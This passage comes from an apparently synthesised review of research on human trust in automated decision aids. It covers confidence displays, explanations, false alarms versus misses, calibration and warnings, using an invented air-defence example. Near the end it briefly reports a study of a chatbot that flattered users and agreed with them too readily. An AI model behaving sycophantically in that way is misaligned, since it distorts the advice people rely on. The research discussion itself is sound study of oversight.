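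The students did pay attention to the ratings. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice, took longer and reported a higher workload. Their general willingness to accept advice changed with the ratings, but they didn't get better at telling right advice from wrong advice.

Much of the conflict probably comes from a difference in how often the systems' low-confidence advice was right. As the 2024 paper points out, McGuirl and Sarter's system was right on 89% of trials when its confidence was high but only 25% when it was low. Automatically rejecting its low-confidence advice would avoid three errors for every correct answer lost, and some pilots reported doing this. With the Recommender, rejecting low-confidence advice would lose three correct answers for every two errors avoided, so a student who could not check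 the advice should have accepted it at either confidence level. Confidence information improves a decision only if it changes what the operator should do, either by making rejection the better choice or by showing which advice to check more closely.

The students needed little help choosing what to check, because they had up to 25 seconds for each mission and no other task. According to the 2024 paper, graded alarms, which distinguish a "warning" from a milder "caution", improved performance in studies where participants had a second, manual task. Du and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since the benefit appeared in the joystick task. Specific error information may help mainly by showing busy people what they can safely leave unchecked. If so, an air-defence operator with thirty tracks on the screen would gain more from it than one with a single track.

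### Showing the reasoning behind a recommendation

The 2024 experiment also tested a more detailed disclosure, which did help. For half the missions, bar graphs showed how the Recommender had calculated each vehicle's scores and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. If it had overlooked a relevant condition, that condition's symbol was missing from the graph, so students could find the error by comparing the graph with the map. The researchers also put harmless errors into a tenth of the correct recommendations so that students could not just reject any advice that contained a mistake.

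With the graphs, students distinguished right from wrong advice better, decided faster and reported a lower workload. This better discrimination came entirely from accepting more of the right advice, by between half and three-quarters of a standard deviation. They rejected wrong advice no more often than before, even though the errors were now visible. Their reliance was still more selective, because the gap between their acceptance of right and wrong advice widened. At the air-defence console, though, this would mean letting fewer hostile aircraft through but attacking no fewer friendly ones.

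*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* describes a similar failure to catch errors. Participants judged whether others had hostile intentions, using an aid that was right 87% of the time. Explaining the aid's advice raised average trust from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale. When the aid was wrong, participants agreed with it 71% of the time, and the explanation did not affect how often they did so.

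The stakes of a decision may prompt people to look for errors more than the display does. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, also asked people to assign uncrewed vehicles to missions. They used payments to make some decisions riskier than others, and participants could pay a financial penalty to check the aid's advice with a calculator. On high-risk decisions, participants checked more often and rejected more of the wrong advice, but their workload was higher. Showing more of the aid's reasoning did not make decisions more accurate, but participants checked less often and no longer took extra time over risky decisions.

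Participants may have checked less because the display already gave them the information they needed, in which case they saved time without doing worse at the task. They may also have relied on the display instead of checking, which would be dangerous with an aid whose errors the display does not reveal. Accuracy did not fall, which favours the first explanation for this task.

Knowing an aid's reliability seems to affect how closely people examine its reasoning. In a later experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants learned before each block of missions whether the aid would be 65% or 90% reliable. More detailed reasoning helped them reject wrong advice from the less reliable aid and made them less likely to reject its good advice. It did not reduce their acceptance of wrong advice from the more reliable aid, perhaps because they no longer examined the reasoning closely. *Weather Forecasting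 Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) found a similar trend in two experiments with 208 and 163 participants. Participants used an automated snowfall forecast to decide whether to close a school, and seeing the raw data tended to help more when the forecast was less reliable.

Short also summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency reduced errors by about one standard deviation in routine use but by less than half as much when the automation failed. Operators depended more on the automation in both situations, and the increase was larger when it failed. Detailed information therefore seems to help people accept good advice more reliably than it helps them catch bad advice.

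### Aids that raise false alarms and aids that miss

Designers can adjust how much evidence an aid needs before it flags an aircraft as hostile. The table compares the invented air-defence aid from earlier with a version that needs stronger evidence but is equally good at distinguishing hostile from friendly aircraft.

| | Flags readily | Flags sparingly |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile aircraft flagged, of 50 | 45 | 30 |
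| Friendly aircraft flagged, of 950 | 95 | 10 |
| "Hostile" flags that are right | 32% | 75% |
| "Clear" labels that are right | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 97% |

The version that flags sparingly is more accurate overall, but it misses 20 hostile aircraft, compared with 5 for the version that flags readily. Operators should question the flags of the version that flags readily and look for aircraft that the sparing version has missed. An operator who knows only the overall error rate cannot tell which to do.

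Sanchez (2006), in *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, tested how people respond to false alarms and misses. Participants steered a simulated agricultural vehicle by hand while an imperfect aid warned of collisions. The two kinds of error produced different patterns of reliance, which depended on whether the alarm was sounding or silent. This supports Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance, although the two are not fully independent.

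Participants also trusted the aid less and thought it less reliable when its errors were recent. An operator who has just seen three false alarms may therefore underestimate an aid with a good long-run record, and disclosing that record could correct the impression. Older participants also adjusted to the aid's characteristics, but took longer.

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested whether it helps to tell people which kind of error to expect. Seventy adults recruited at a Canadian university looked for mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. An aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. It was right on 83% of images throughout, but gave 6 false alarms and 11 misses per 100 images in one block, and 12 false alarms and 5 misses in another. Only half the participants knew which setting was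 in use.

Participants who knew the aid's setting trusted the aid more, but they were no better at finding mines. Disclosure did affect their response bias. Participants who did not know the setting reported mines more readily when the aid did, although mines were no more common, while those who knew it kept their standard for reporting a mine almost constant. Neither group benefited much from the aid, since participants averaged 81% and 82% correct with it and 84% in their second block without it.

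Disclosure may have failed to improve detection because participants heard a false-alarm rate, which they would have had to convert before using. Based on the error counts, 87% of the rectangles marked real mines in the first setting and 79% in the second, while the share of unmarked images that were safe rose from 80% to 88%. The script also gave the false-alarm rates as 12% or 24% of "the trials", but these were percentages of the images without mines. Anyone who took the words literally would have expected twice as many false alarms as occurred. Knocton and colleagues suggest that predictive values might work better.

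*Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) examines how an imperfect aid's tendency towards one kind of error affects trust and dependence in a simulated drone collision-avoidance task, a setting closer to current military work. Drone operators face the same trade-off as the air-defence crew, because an aid that rarely misses an obstacle will usually give more false alarms.

### When the displayed confidence is wrong

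The case for confidence displays assumes that the confidence is accurate, and it may not be. A system's confidence is calibrated if it is right on 90% of the cases it marks as 90% likely, on 60% of those it marks as 60%, and so on. If jamming cuts the air-defence aid's accuracy to 50% while the screen still shows "hostile, 90%", the display will make the operator more likely to accept a wrong label than if it had shown no figure. (Language models that express their uncertainty in words raise the same problem.)

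Unfamiliar objects are a common cause of false confidence. *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, 2025) explains that many image classifiers are built on the assumption that every object belongs to a category from their training. A model trained on cats and dogs may therefore label a squirrel "cat" with high confidence. Engineers have built calibrated models that give low confidence to likely errors and to objects outside the training categories. In earlier research cited in the paper, people using calibrated models performed better and decided faster than people using ordinary ones. People performed worst and reported the least trust when a model performed badly but gave high confidence. These findings support both sides because they show that false confidence does harm and that engineers can reduce it.

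Harris and colleagues then tested whether it matters why a model's confidence is low. In each round, 130 online participants had 18 seconds to correct a model's labels on 15 pictures. Five labels were wrong, and a yellow border marked each of these as low-confidence. For some participants, the errors were all on cats and dogs, which the model should have recognised. For others, they were all on animals unfamiliar to the model. Participants in the second group felt that they understood the model better and responded faster, but they corrected fewer errors. Accurate warnings therefore did not ensure that people fixed the mistakes.

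A change in the base rate can also make a calibrated display wrong, even if the aid works as well as before. If the air-defence console showed "32%" beside each flag, based on testing in which 5% of aircraft were hostile, it would overstate the danger about sevenfold on a watch when only 0.5% were. Someone would have to update the estimate as the threat changed, and an operator who believed it was out of date would need to know which way to adjust it.

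Jamming and unfamiliar aircraft also make a single accuracy figure wrong, so these problems are not a reason to give one instead. They do mean that developers should test the confidence values as well as the labels, by counting how often the aid is right at each confidence level. Showing that the aid is right between 87% and 93% of the time when it reports 90% confidence takes about 400 cases at that level. An armed force could collect that many in exercises, but the counts would no longer apply once an enemy used a new kind of jamming or a drone that the aid had never encountered.

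## The view that operators learn more from what they see than from what they are told

When published accuracy figures no longer apply, operators can still judge an aid by watching what it does. Some researchers think that even when the figures do apply, what people see a system do affects their trust and reliance more than what they are told about it. If so, an armed force would gain more from letting operators watch the aid work and find out afterwards whether it was right than from refining its disclosures.

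### Stated and observed accuracy

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested how people react when they see a good forecaster make mistakes. In the first of its five studies, 361 people used application data to predict how well business students had later performed. All were told that a statistical model based on hundreds of past students could also predict this. Some participants then saw the true results for 15 students beside the model's forecasts, their own forecasts or both, while others saw no results. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

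In five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, with 2,367 participants in total, people who had seen a model's forecasts were less likely to choose it over their own, even if they had watched it do better than they did. The pattern also held when the alternative was another person's forecasts. Everyone had read the same favourable description of the model, so seeing its errors evidently influenced them more than the description did. Dietvorst and colleagues think people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

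However, errors are unusually visible in forecasting. A prediction of a student's class rank is nearly always off by some amount, so someone who watches 15 forecasts sees about 15 errors. An aid that labels aircraft "hostile" or "friendly" is right most of the time, so watching it might discourage operators less.

A later set of experiments varied both what people heard about a model and how well it then performed. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) asked 1,994 online participants to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. After each prediction, participants saw a model's answer and could change their own. Some had read that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, and others had read nothing about its accuracy. After 20 predictions, a screen showed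 participants their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

Before that screen, the stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often participants switched to the model's answer when they disagreed with it, and afterwards it explained 1.4%. Participants in every group also agreed with the model more often after the feedback, including those who had read that it was 95% accurate and then learned that it had been 80% accurate. Evidence of its errors did not deter them, probably because about 97% of them had done worse than the model. They could also take its advice one case at a time, whereas people in the 2015 studies had to hand over all ten decisions or none.

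Stated accuracy sometimes kept its influence after participants learned how the model had performed. In a second experiment, with 757 people, a stated accuracy of 60% rather than 90% made no detectable difference once participants learned that the model had got only 55% right, but the stated figure still mattered when the model had got everything right. In a third experiment, with a wider gap between the stated figures (50% and 90%), both stated and observed accuracy affected how often people followed the model.

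Operators can reasonably discount a stated accuracy figure when they see a system perform very poorly. A model that is 90% accurate will get 16 or fewer of 20 predictions right about 13% of the time, so a score of 80% is weak evidence against the claim. It will get 11 or fewer right in only about one in 17,000 sets of 20, so an operator who sees a score of 55% should conclude that the published figure does not apply to the cases in front of them.

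Participants in these experiments received no feedback on individual predictions and learned the model's "observed accuracy" by reading a figure on a screen. The experiments therefore compared two disclosures, one about past test data and one about the participant's own recent cases, and do not cleanly separate seeing from being told. For the air-defence console, this suggests that a report on how the aid performed during last night's watch could influence operators more than the manufacturer's stated error rate.

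Other work also suggests that figures about a system have limited effect. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that a model's stated and observed accuracy generally affected people's trust in it, and their willingness to follow it, more than the confidence it displayed. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) used familiar analogies to explain accuracy figures, but better understanding did not necessarily improve people's reliance on the system or the joint result.

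### Five introductions and five sets of cases

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison of disclosure with experience. In October 2025, 418 adults chosen to represent the UK population each assessed an AI system's output on 15 images of skin lesions. Beside each image they saw a score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a reliability score showing how closely the image resembled the system's training data, and a map of the areas that had most influenced the result. They rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, both from 0 to 100.

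Participants received one of five introductions. One had no examples, and the others showed confident predictions, unconfident predictions, one of each, or one of each plus a demonstration of the system's limits. The demonstration showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction for the same lesion. The researchers also assigned each participant one of five sets of cases, and the system's performance varied between sets. Every set included at least one false alarm and one missed melanoma.

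The average ratings, as estimated by the researchers' statistical models, were as follows.

| Introduction | Trust in each prediction | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 67 | 69 |
| Confident predictions | 70 | 70 |
| Unconfident predictions | 71 | 73 |
| One of each | 71 | 72 |
| One of each, plus the system's limits | 73 | 75 |

The group that saw the system's limits rated its trust about 6 points higher than the group that saw no examples, and its estimates of accuracy were higher by about the same amount. Showing people that small changes to a photograph can disrupt the system should, if anything, lower both. People may have taken the frankness as a sign of quality, or any extra material may have made the system seem more familiar. The best test of the effect of the limits themselves is the comparison with the group that saw the same kinds of examples without them, where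 the difference was only 2 or 3 points and not statistically significant.

Whether the higher ratings were also more accurate depends on the measure of performance. Ventura and colleagues compared the ratings with six measures of the system's performance, including its overall accuracy and the share of melanomas it caught. The limits group and the no-examples group differed significantly in how closely their trust ratings matched performance on three of the six measures, and in how closely their estimates of accuracy matched it on four. On a general trust questionnaire, the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for characteristics such as participants' general tendency to trust AI.

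Ventura and colleagues conclude that the particular predictions people saw influenced them more than the introduction did. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variance in how closely case-by-case trust matched the system's performance, while the introductions added about 3%.

That conclusion is doubtful, because much of the 31% could result from how calibration is calculated. If everyone had rated every prediction at 70, those whose set was 70% accurate would have looked perfectly calibrated, and those whose set was 50% accurate would have been 20 points out. The case set would then have explained all the variance in calibration without having affected anyone's ratings. The trust ratings themselves are a better guide to what influenced people. The case sets explained 6.4% of the variance in those ratings and the introductions added 5.4%, so the two mattered about equally.

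Participants also had little chance to learn from experience, because they never found out which lesions were melanomas. They could see a low reliability score, but not whether the system had made a mistake. Unsurprisingly, the researchers found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases. It may have improved undetected, because they could not fit a dependable statistical model of calibration over time. An air-defence operator who never learns what the aircraft were is in the same position, even after watching many tracks.

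The participants were members of the public who gave ratings but made no decisions about patients. They all learned the system's overall accuracy beforehand, so the experiment compares several ways of adding to that disclosure and can't show what would have happened without it.

### A robot that showed its reasoning

Participants saw the robot's errors in the US Army study *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, 2020). They monitored a simulated infantry squad and its small ground robot on a training course while also looking out for targets. The soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misread the events. Its display always showed its actions, the reasons for them and the expected outcome, and in some trials also showed the logic behind its decisions.

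After seeing an error, participants rated the robot as less reliable even when it made no more mistakes. According to the Army Research Laboratory, these ratings slowly recovered, but participants' confidence in them stayed low for the remaining trials. Showing participants the extra logic did not prevent either effect, and it increased trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information.

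The lasting loss of confidence may have been sensible, since someone who has seen a robot fail after several successes has good reason to be less sure how reliable it is, even after a few more successes. The study tests the effect of showing a system's reasoning better than the effect of disclosing its errors, because the robot's display explained what it was doing but not how often it would fail. Participants only watched the robot, so the results do not show whether they would have accepted its advice less often. Neither the errors nor the extra reasoning on the display affected how well participants detected targets.

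*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports an experiment with a similar result for trust but a different one for performance. Trust was much higher for a more reliable aid, and a more transparent display did not change it. The display did cut the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds. As in Du and colleagues' experiment, information helped people without changing how much they trusted the aid.

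### When reliability rises or falls

If people learn mainly from what they see, their trust should follow a system's performance as it changes. *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 98 people, who judged whether briefly displayed patterns contained more blue or more orange. The task was hard because the colors were split 51 to 49. An aid gave its answer first. Over 300 trials, its accuracy either rose in steps from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%. Participants knew its accuracy might vary, but nobody told them when or in which direction.

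In the first experiment, trust fell whether the aid got worse or better. People who started with an aid no more accurate than a coin toss kept losing trust in it even as it approached perfect accuracy. In a second experiment, the aid started at 70% accuracy, and trust rose with its accuracy. This agrees with Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, who found that people could perceive a system's accuracy by using it, and that trust grew above roughly 70% accuracy and declined below it.

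Even the participants who started at 70% did not make full use of the improvement. Their aid was perfect for the last three blocks of 50 trials, so accepting its every answer would have given them a perfect score, but their accuracy stayed between 80% and 85%.

Participants in these experiments never learned whether an answer was correct, so the improvement may have been hard to see. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Reliable Automation*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) showed 80 people the right answer after every trial, but trust still did not follow the aid's changing accuracy. People who started with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout than people who started with a poor one, even though by the end the first aid was no more accurate than chance and the second was always right.

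Participants apparently formed an impression early and kept it through hundreds of trials that contradicted it, which is a serious problem for any simple claim that people learn from what they see. A defender of that claim could reply that the early impression also came from experience, but then the advice to let operators watch the aid is safe only if the aid's early performance is typical.

Behaviour may adapt better than trust. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked another 80 people to answer before seeing the aid's advice, and then let them change their answers. Trust stayed flat, but people tended to switch to the aid's answer more often as the aid improved and less often as it deteriorated. The trend in each group was weak on its own.

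They may have switched more often because they had more doubtful answers to change, even if they had not noticed the improvement. A nearly perfect aid disagrees with people mainly when they are wrong, and they are probably least sure of their wrong answers.

### How memory could produce trust

*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation of how experience turns into trust. It describes a computer simulation of an operator whose trust comes from memories of how earlier cases turned out, with no special faculty for trust. Each memory, or instance, records the situation, the choice and the outcome. When the simulated operator faces a new case, it recalls similar ones and averages their outcomes to form its expectation of the aid.

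Memories count for more if they closely resemble the present case, or if they are recent or often repeated. Leaving out random noise, the strength of a memory depends on how long ago each occurrence was:

strength = ln(t₁^−0.5 + t₂^−0.5 + t₃^−0.5 + …)

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the times since each occurrence. Something that happened one minute ago adds 1 to the sum, something four minutes ago adds 0.5, and something 100 minutes ago adds 0.1.

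The formula suggests why a briefing might lose its influence. Suppose, as a simplification, that a memory's weight is proportional to this sum and that a briefing counts as one event. If an operator heard an error rate 100 minutes ago and has since seen the aid label one aircraft correctly in each of the last ten minutes, the briefing has a weight of 0.1 and the ten successes have a combined weight of about 5. The simulation treats instructions in a similar way. It starts with three memories, which could have come from a short practice session or from thinking about the instructions, and adds another after every trial.

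The simulated operator searched drone images for a target over 143 trials. Before each search it chose between an automated pointer, which appeared at once and was right 70% of the time, and a human commander's pointer, which was always right but took five seconds. It estimated the automated pointer's reliability at between 77% and 81%, close to the estimates people gave in an earlier experiment with the same task, though that experiment had only 16 participants.

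Lebiere and colleagues then made the automated pointer fail more often, as an enemy might. When they spread the extra failures evenly and the display showed only the age of the pointer's data, the simulated operator chose the commander on 40% of trials, up from 28%. When they put the same number of failures into the first third of the trials, it chose the commander on 49%. Putting them in the middle third had about the same effect as spreading them evenly.

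Early failures probably do the most harm because the operator has few good memories of the aid to weigh against them. An operator who then turns to the commander forms fewer new memories of the aid, and in Lee and See's account this loop makes distrust persist.

In the simulation, disclosure also mattered more than the view's supporters might expect. The pointer failed whenever its data were more than 24 hours old or came from a single sensor. When the display showed only one of these facts, the pointer would have failed on about 48% of the trials on which the simulated operator chose the commander. When it showed both, the figure rose to 81%. The simulated operator learned from experience what old data meant, but could tell only from the display that the data were old. Disclosure and experience worked together, at least when the disclosed information came with each case and predicted the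 outcome.

The formula does not explain Holland and Neyedli's finding that people trusted an aid whose accuracy fell from 100% to 50% more, even at the end, than one whose accuracy rose from 50% to 100%. Applied to 300 trials with feedback, with weights proportional to the sum, the formula implies that people would finish by expecting about 84% accuracy from the rising aid and about 66% from the falling one. First impressions evidently last longer than this kind of forgetting allows.

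### Failures that operators may never see

The best reply to this view is that operators can't learn from failures they never encounter. The simulated pointer was wrong on 30% of trials, and Yin and colleagues' model was wrong on 20% of cases in their main experiment. People can learn a lot from errors that frequent, but the failures that matter most in air defence may be much rarer.

Suppose the air-defence aid labels an airliner hostile under an unusual combination of conditions that arises once in 10,000 tracks. An operator who handles 2,000 tracks during a posting has about an 82% chance of never seeing this error. An operator who never sees it will learn, correctly, that the aid can cope with ordinary traffic, but will be unprepared for a mistake that could kill everyone aboard an airliner. If the error depends on a kind of jamming that an enemy is saving for a war, nobody will see it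 in peacetime.

Even common failures can go unnoticed. If the aid labels a hostile reconnaissance aircraft friendly and the aircraft flies home, the operator may remember the label as a success. Lebiere and colleagues point out that remote operators of uncrewed vehicles often can't observe them directly and may get information about their performance late or never. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* used a failing navigation system for 24 hours and learned nothing from the experience until the ship ran aground.

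Experience also varies between operators. If 100 operators each watch an aid that is right 95% of the time, about 36 will see no errors in their first 20 tracks, and about 8 will see three or more. If first impressions last, these operators could rely on the same aid quite differently for months. Yin and colleagues similarly warn that people may wrongly distrust an accurate model that happens to do badly at first. A shared record of the aid's performance would give all 100 operators the same evidence, even if it did not completely override what each had seen.

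Rare and grave failures must therefore be disclosed to operators or simulated, for example in training. Disclosure alone is difficult because, under the memory formula, a warning heard once has to compete in memory with thousands of uneventful tracks. Repeating the warning on the screen when the dangerous conditions arise should work better than a briefing months before. But the console can do that only if it detects the conditions, and it may not detect a new form of jamming.

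## The view that disclosure can make decisions worse

Some researchers think that disclosing a system's errors can make decisions worse, even when the disclosure is accurate. In their view, extra information, such as a warning beside a risky track, can confuse or overload operators who have only a few seconds to read it. They also think that a general warning can put operators off good advice as well as bad, and that disclosing some of a system's faults can make it seem more dependable than it is. Experiments give some support to the claims about confusion and general warnings, but hardly any have tested the claim about false reassurance.

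### When a reason helps and a further detail does not

The best evidence that added information can do harm comes from two experiments for the US Army Research Laboratory. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, studied complacency, which they measured by counting how many wrong suggestions people accepted. (This also counts honest mistakes.)

Participants, recruited through the University of Central Florida, supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions from their commander. When the convoy neared a possible hazard, a software agent called RoboLeader suggested a change of route. It made 18 suggestions over three half-hour missions, and 6 of them were wrong. The commander sent messages reporting whether each hazard was real or had cleared, so an attentive participant could have decided correctly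 every time without the agent.

Each experiment had 60 participants in three groups of 20. One group saw only the suggestion, and a second also saw the reason for it, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third saw the suggestion, the reason and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the report behind it. In the first experiment, the map showed hazards on the planned route only. In the second, it also showed hazards on the alternative route, and RoboLeader's reasons covered both routes and gave each hazard a high, medium or low weight.

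| Information shown | Wrong suggestions accepted, of 6 | Right suggestions rejected, of 12 | Correct decisions, of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.1 |
| First experiment: reason added | 1.15 | 1.10 | 15.7 |
| First experiment: reason and age of report added | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.7 |
| Second experiment: suggestion only | 1.00 | 3.75 | 13.2 |
| Second experiment: reasons added | 0.90 | 3.80 | 13.3 |
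| Second experiment: reasons and age of reports added | 1.50 | 3.10 | 13.4 |

(The published averages for the first experiment do not quite add up to 18.)

In the first experiment, seeing the reason cut the number of wrong suggestions people accepted by about two-thirds, while hardly increasing the number of right ones they rejected. This selective reliance supports disclosure. However, adding the age of the report undid most of the gain, raising the number of wrong suggestions accepted from 1.15 to 2.65. That rise was statistically significant, but the fall in correct decisions from 15.7 to 14.7 was not.

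Wright and colleagues think the age of the report created ambiguity. Participants knew what the number meant, but nobody had told them how to weigh it, and people who are unsure may defer to the machine. The researchers had also expected the extra detail to overload people, but neither workload ratings nor eye tracking showed this. Participants who saw the report's age reported less time pressure and frustration than those who saw only the reason. They also trusted the agent more, with an average of 61.6 compared with 54.4 on a scale from 12 to 84. Perhaps the number made the suggestion look better researched. The experiment did not measure how participants interpreted the number, so ambiguity remains a plausible guess.

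In the second experiment, the reasons had little effect on how many wrong suggestions people accepted, and the differences between groups were not significant. There was little room for improvement, because people who saw only the suggestion accepted just one wrong suggestion in six. With groups of 20, the experiment could also detect only fairly large effects. However, participants who saw the age of the reports spotted significantly fewer threats on the camera feeds, so the longer messages may have distracted them from that task.

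Both experiments probably underestimate how much reading reasons harms performance, because the simulation paused from the moment a participant acknowledged a suggestion until they made a decision. In the second experiment, people took about 12.5 seconds to decide when suggestions came with reasons and 10.9 when they did not. The difference was not statistically significant, but an air-defence operator who needed even one extra second per track would fall behind during a raid.

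The largest contrast in the table is between the two experiments. Participants who saw only the suggestion accepted far fewer wrong suggestions in the second experiment than in the first, but they also rejected more than four times as many right ones. Knowing more about the routes apparently made them more willing to overrule the agent, whether or not it was right. The two experiments used different people and somewhat different tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive. But it does show how counting only the wrong suggestions accepted could make extra information look like a success when participants made no more correct decisions overall.

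### Displays that made little difference

Other experiments with detailed displays found neither much benefit nor much harm. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, asked 45 students to monitor a simulated ground robot travelling with an infantry squad. One group of 15 saw only the robot's current condition, such as its battery level. A second group also saw areas of shelling, radio jamming or difficult terrain that could affect it. A third group saw all this plus the robot's projected condition and which information was uncertain.

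On one trust questionnaire, only the second group's average rose during the session, from 57.2 to 60.7 on a scale from 11 to 77. The third group's average fell slightly, from 61.5 to 60.1. This fall is not good evidence that information about uncertainty damaged trust, because the two groups finished almost level and differed mainly in where they started. None of the comparisons between individual groups was significant. On another trust questionnaire, only the second group's average also rose, but the groups' changes did not differ significantly.

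The displays also had no clear effect on situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. The groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76% on the questions that all of them had the information to answer. An overall test found a significant difference in the pattern of answers, but follow-up tests did not identify where it lay. The students only watched the robot and answered questions, so the experiment did not test whether the fuller displays would change decisions.

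*The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding*, a master's thesis (Lehman, 2019), measured something closer to reliance. Sixty-one students used a joystick to keep a drifting marker on target while looking for tanks in terrain images. An aid assessed each image and showed its conclusion, either alone or with one or two supporting analyses. The aid was right 60% of the time for some students and 90% for others. Students could judge each image themselves or hand the search to the aid for the rest of a five-image block.

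Students trusted the more reliable aid more, rating it 9.5 out of 12 against 6.9 for the less reliable one. The amount of explanation had no significant effect on trust or on how often or how quickly students handed over the search. This is weak evidence that explanation makes no difference, because only 26 of the 61 students ever did so. Handing over also meant accepting the aid's verdicts on later images before seeing them, so an explanation of one verdict could not help much with the choice.

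In a later analysis, Lehman found that trust fell as the amount of explanation rose. But that analysis compared trust after only three of the twelve blocks, one for each amount of explanation. Those blocks came at different points in the session, and trust was changing throughout the session, so time rather than explanation could have caused the difference.

These two studies suggest that operators may get nothing from information that is irrelevant to the choices they have to make. They give little reason to think that detailed displays are dangerous.

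### Warnings that apply to everything

A general warning, such as "this system can make mistakes", is short enough to avoid overload, but it applies equally to every output. Knowing that the system could make mistakes helped the pilots in Lee and See's review, who could check their display against raw data. An operator with little other information may only be able to respond by accepting fewer of the aid's recommendations.

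*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a standing disclaimer, modelled on ChatGPT's, that appeared with every piece of advice from a language model. It also tested highlighting the words the model was uncertain about, and rewriting the advice to imply an answer without stating it. The 400 participants answered logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated quantities in pictures, such as the number of chickpeas.

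*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review that summarises the results, reports that each of the three methods reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the experiment but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. If people reject more bad advice without getting better at telling it from good advice, they must also be rejecting more good advice, which can do more harm than good when most advice is right. In some conditions, participants also became more confident after relying on the model when they should not have, or failing to rely on it when they should have. A warning that has this effect is worse than one that has no effect, because it gives people less reason to recheck their mistaken decisions.

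A warning may also fail to make people more cautious. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that flattered its users and agreed with them too readily. A label disclosing only that the adviser was an AI changed neither what people thought of it nor how much its advice influenced them. More detailed labels, which described the flattery and its effects, changed people's opinion of the chatbot but did not make them less susceptible to its advice.

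These experiments do not show whether any initial effect of a warning lasts. The paper on the 2024 experiment acknowledges that a fixed disclaimer may lose its force over long use. There is good reason to expect this at the air-defence console. If the aid labels 95% of aircraft correctly, a warning on every track is unnecessary 19 times out of 20. Operators would learn to ignore it, as they learn to ignore an alarm that is usually false.

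### Reassurance from admitted faults

Suppose the air-defence aid displays a warning whenever an airliner descends steeply with a weak transponder signal, because it often mislabels such aircraft. The operator becomes more careful with steep descents. They may also assume the developers have found and disclosed all the aid's weaknesses, and stop looking for others. If the aid also fails under an untested kind of jamming, the warning could make the operator more likely to accept a wrong label caused by jamming.

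The operator's inference has some basis, because a developer who has found and published one fault has probably looked for more. The disclosure is therefore some evidence of careful testing, but poor evidence of how the system performs in conditions the tests did not cover.

Researchers have argued that this kind of false reassurance occurs, but they have tested the claim much less. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people gave 378 ratings of short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top. In written comments, some participants took the disclaimers about AI as a sign of honesty. One wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits and increased their confidence in the information.

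Such comments show that the reaction occurs, but not how common it is or whether it changes decisions. Todkar reports how trust varied between the three subjects, but not whether it was higher with a disclaimer than without. Participants also rated how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion, averaging 3.12 out of 5 for paragraphs with no disclaimer and 3.23 to 3.40 for the rest. These ratings hardly depended on whether a disclaimer was there, so little can be concluded from them about its influence.

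There is better evidence that disclosing faults can raise trust. It did so in Knocton and colleagues' sonar experiment, and in Dzindolet and colleagues' studies even when the aid did not deserve the trust. False reassurance also requires that people become worse at noticing undisclosed faults, which none of these experiments measured.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* offers a related explanation for its results. Labels may give people a false sense that they understand how the system works, and earlier research has linked that feeling to greater reliance. The experiment did not test this explanation.

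Research on human advisers gives a little evidence against a broad version of the idea, that seeing errors caught makes the whole arrangement seem safe. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students planning their courses with a human adviser. For some, the adviser missed an invalid choice. Depending on the group, an AI then flagged it automatically, the AI found it when the adviser asked for a check, or the adviser found it alone in a rule book. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

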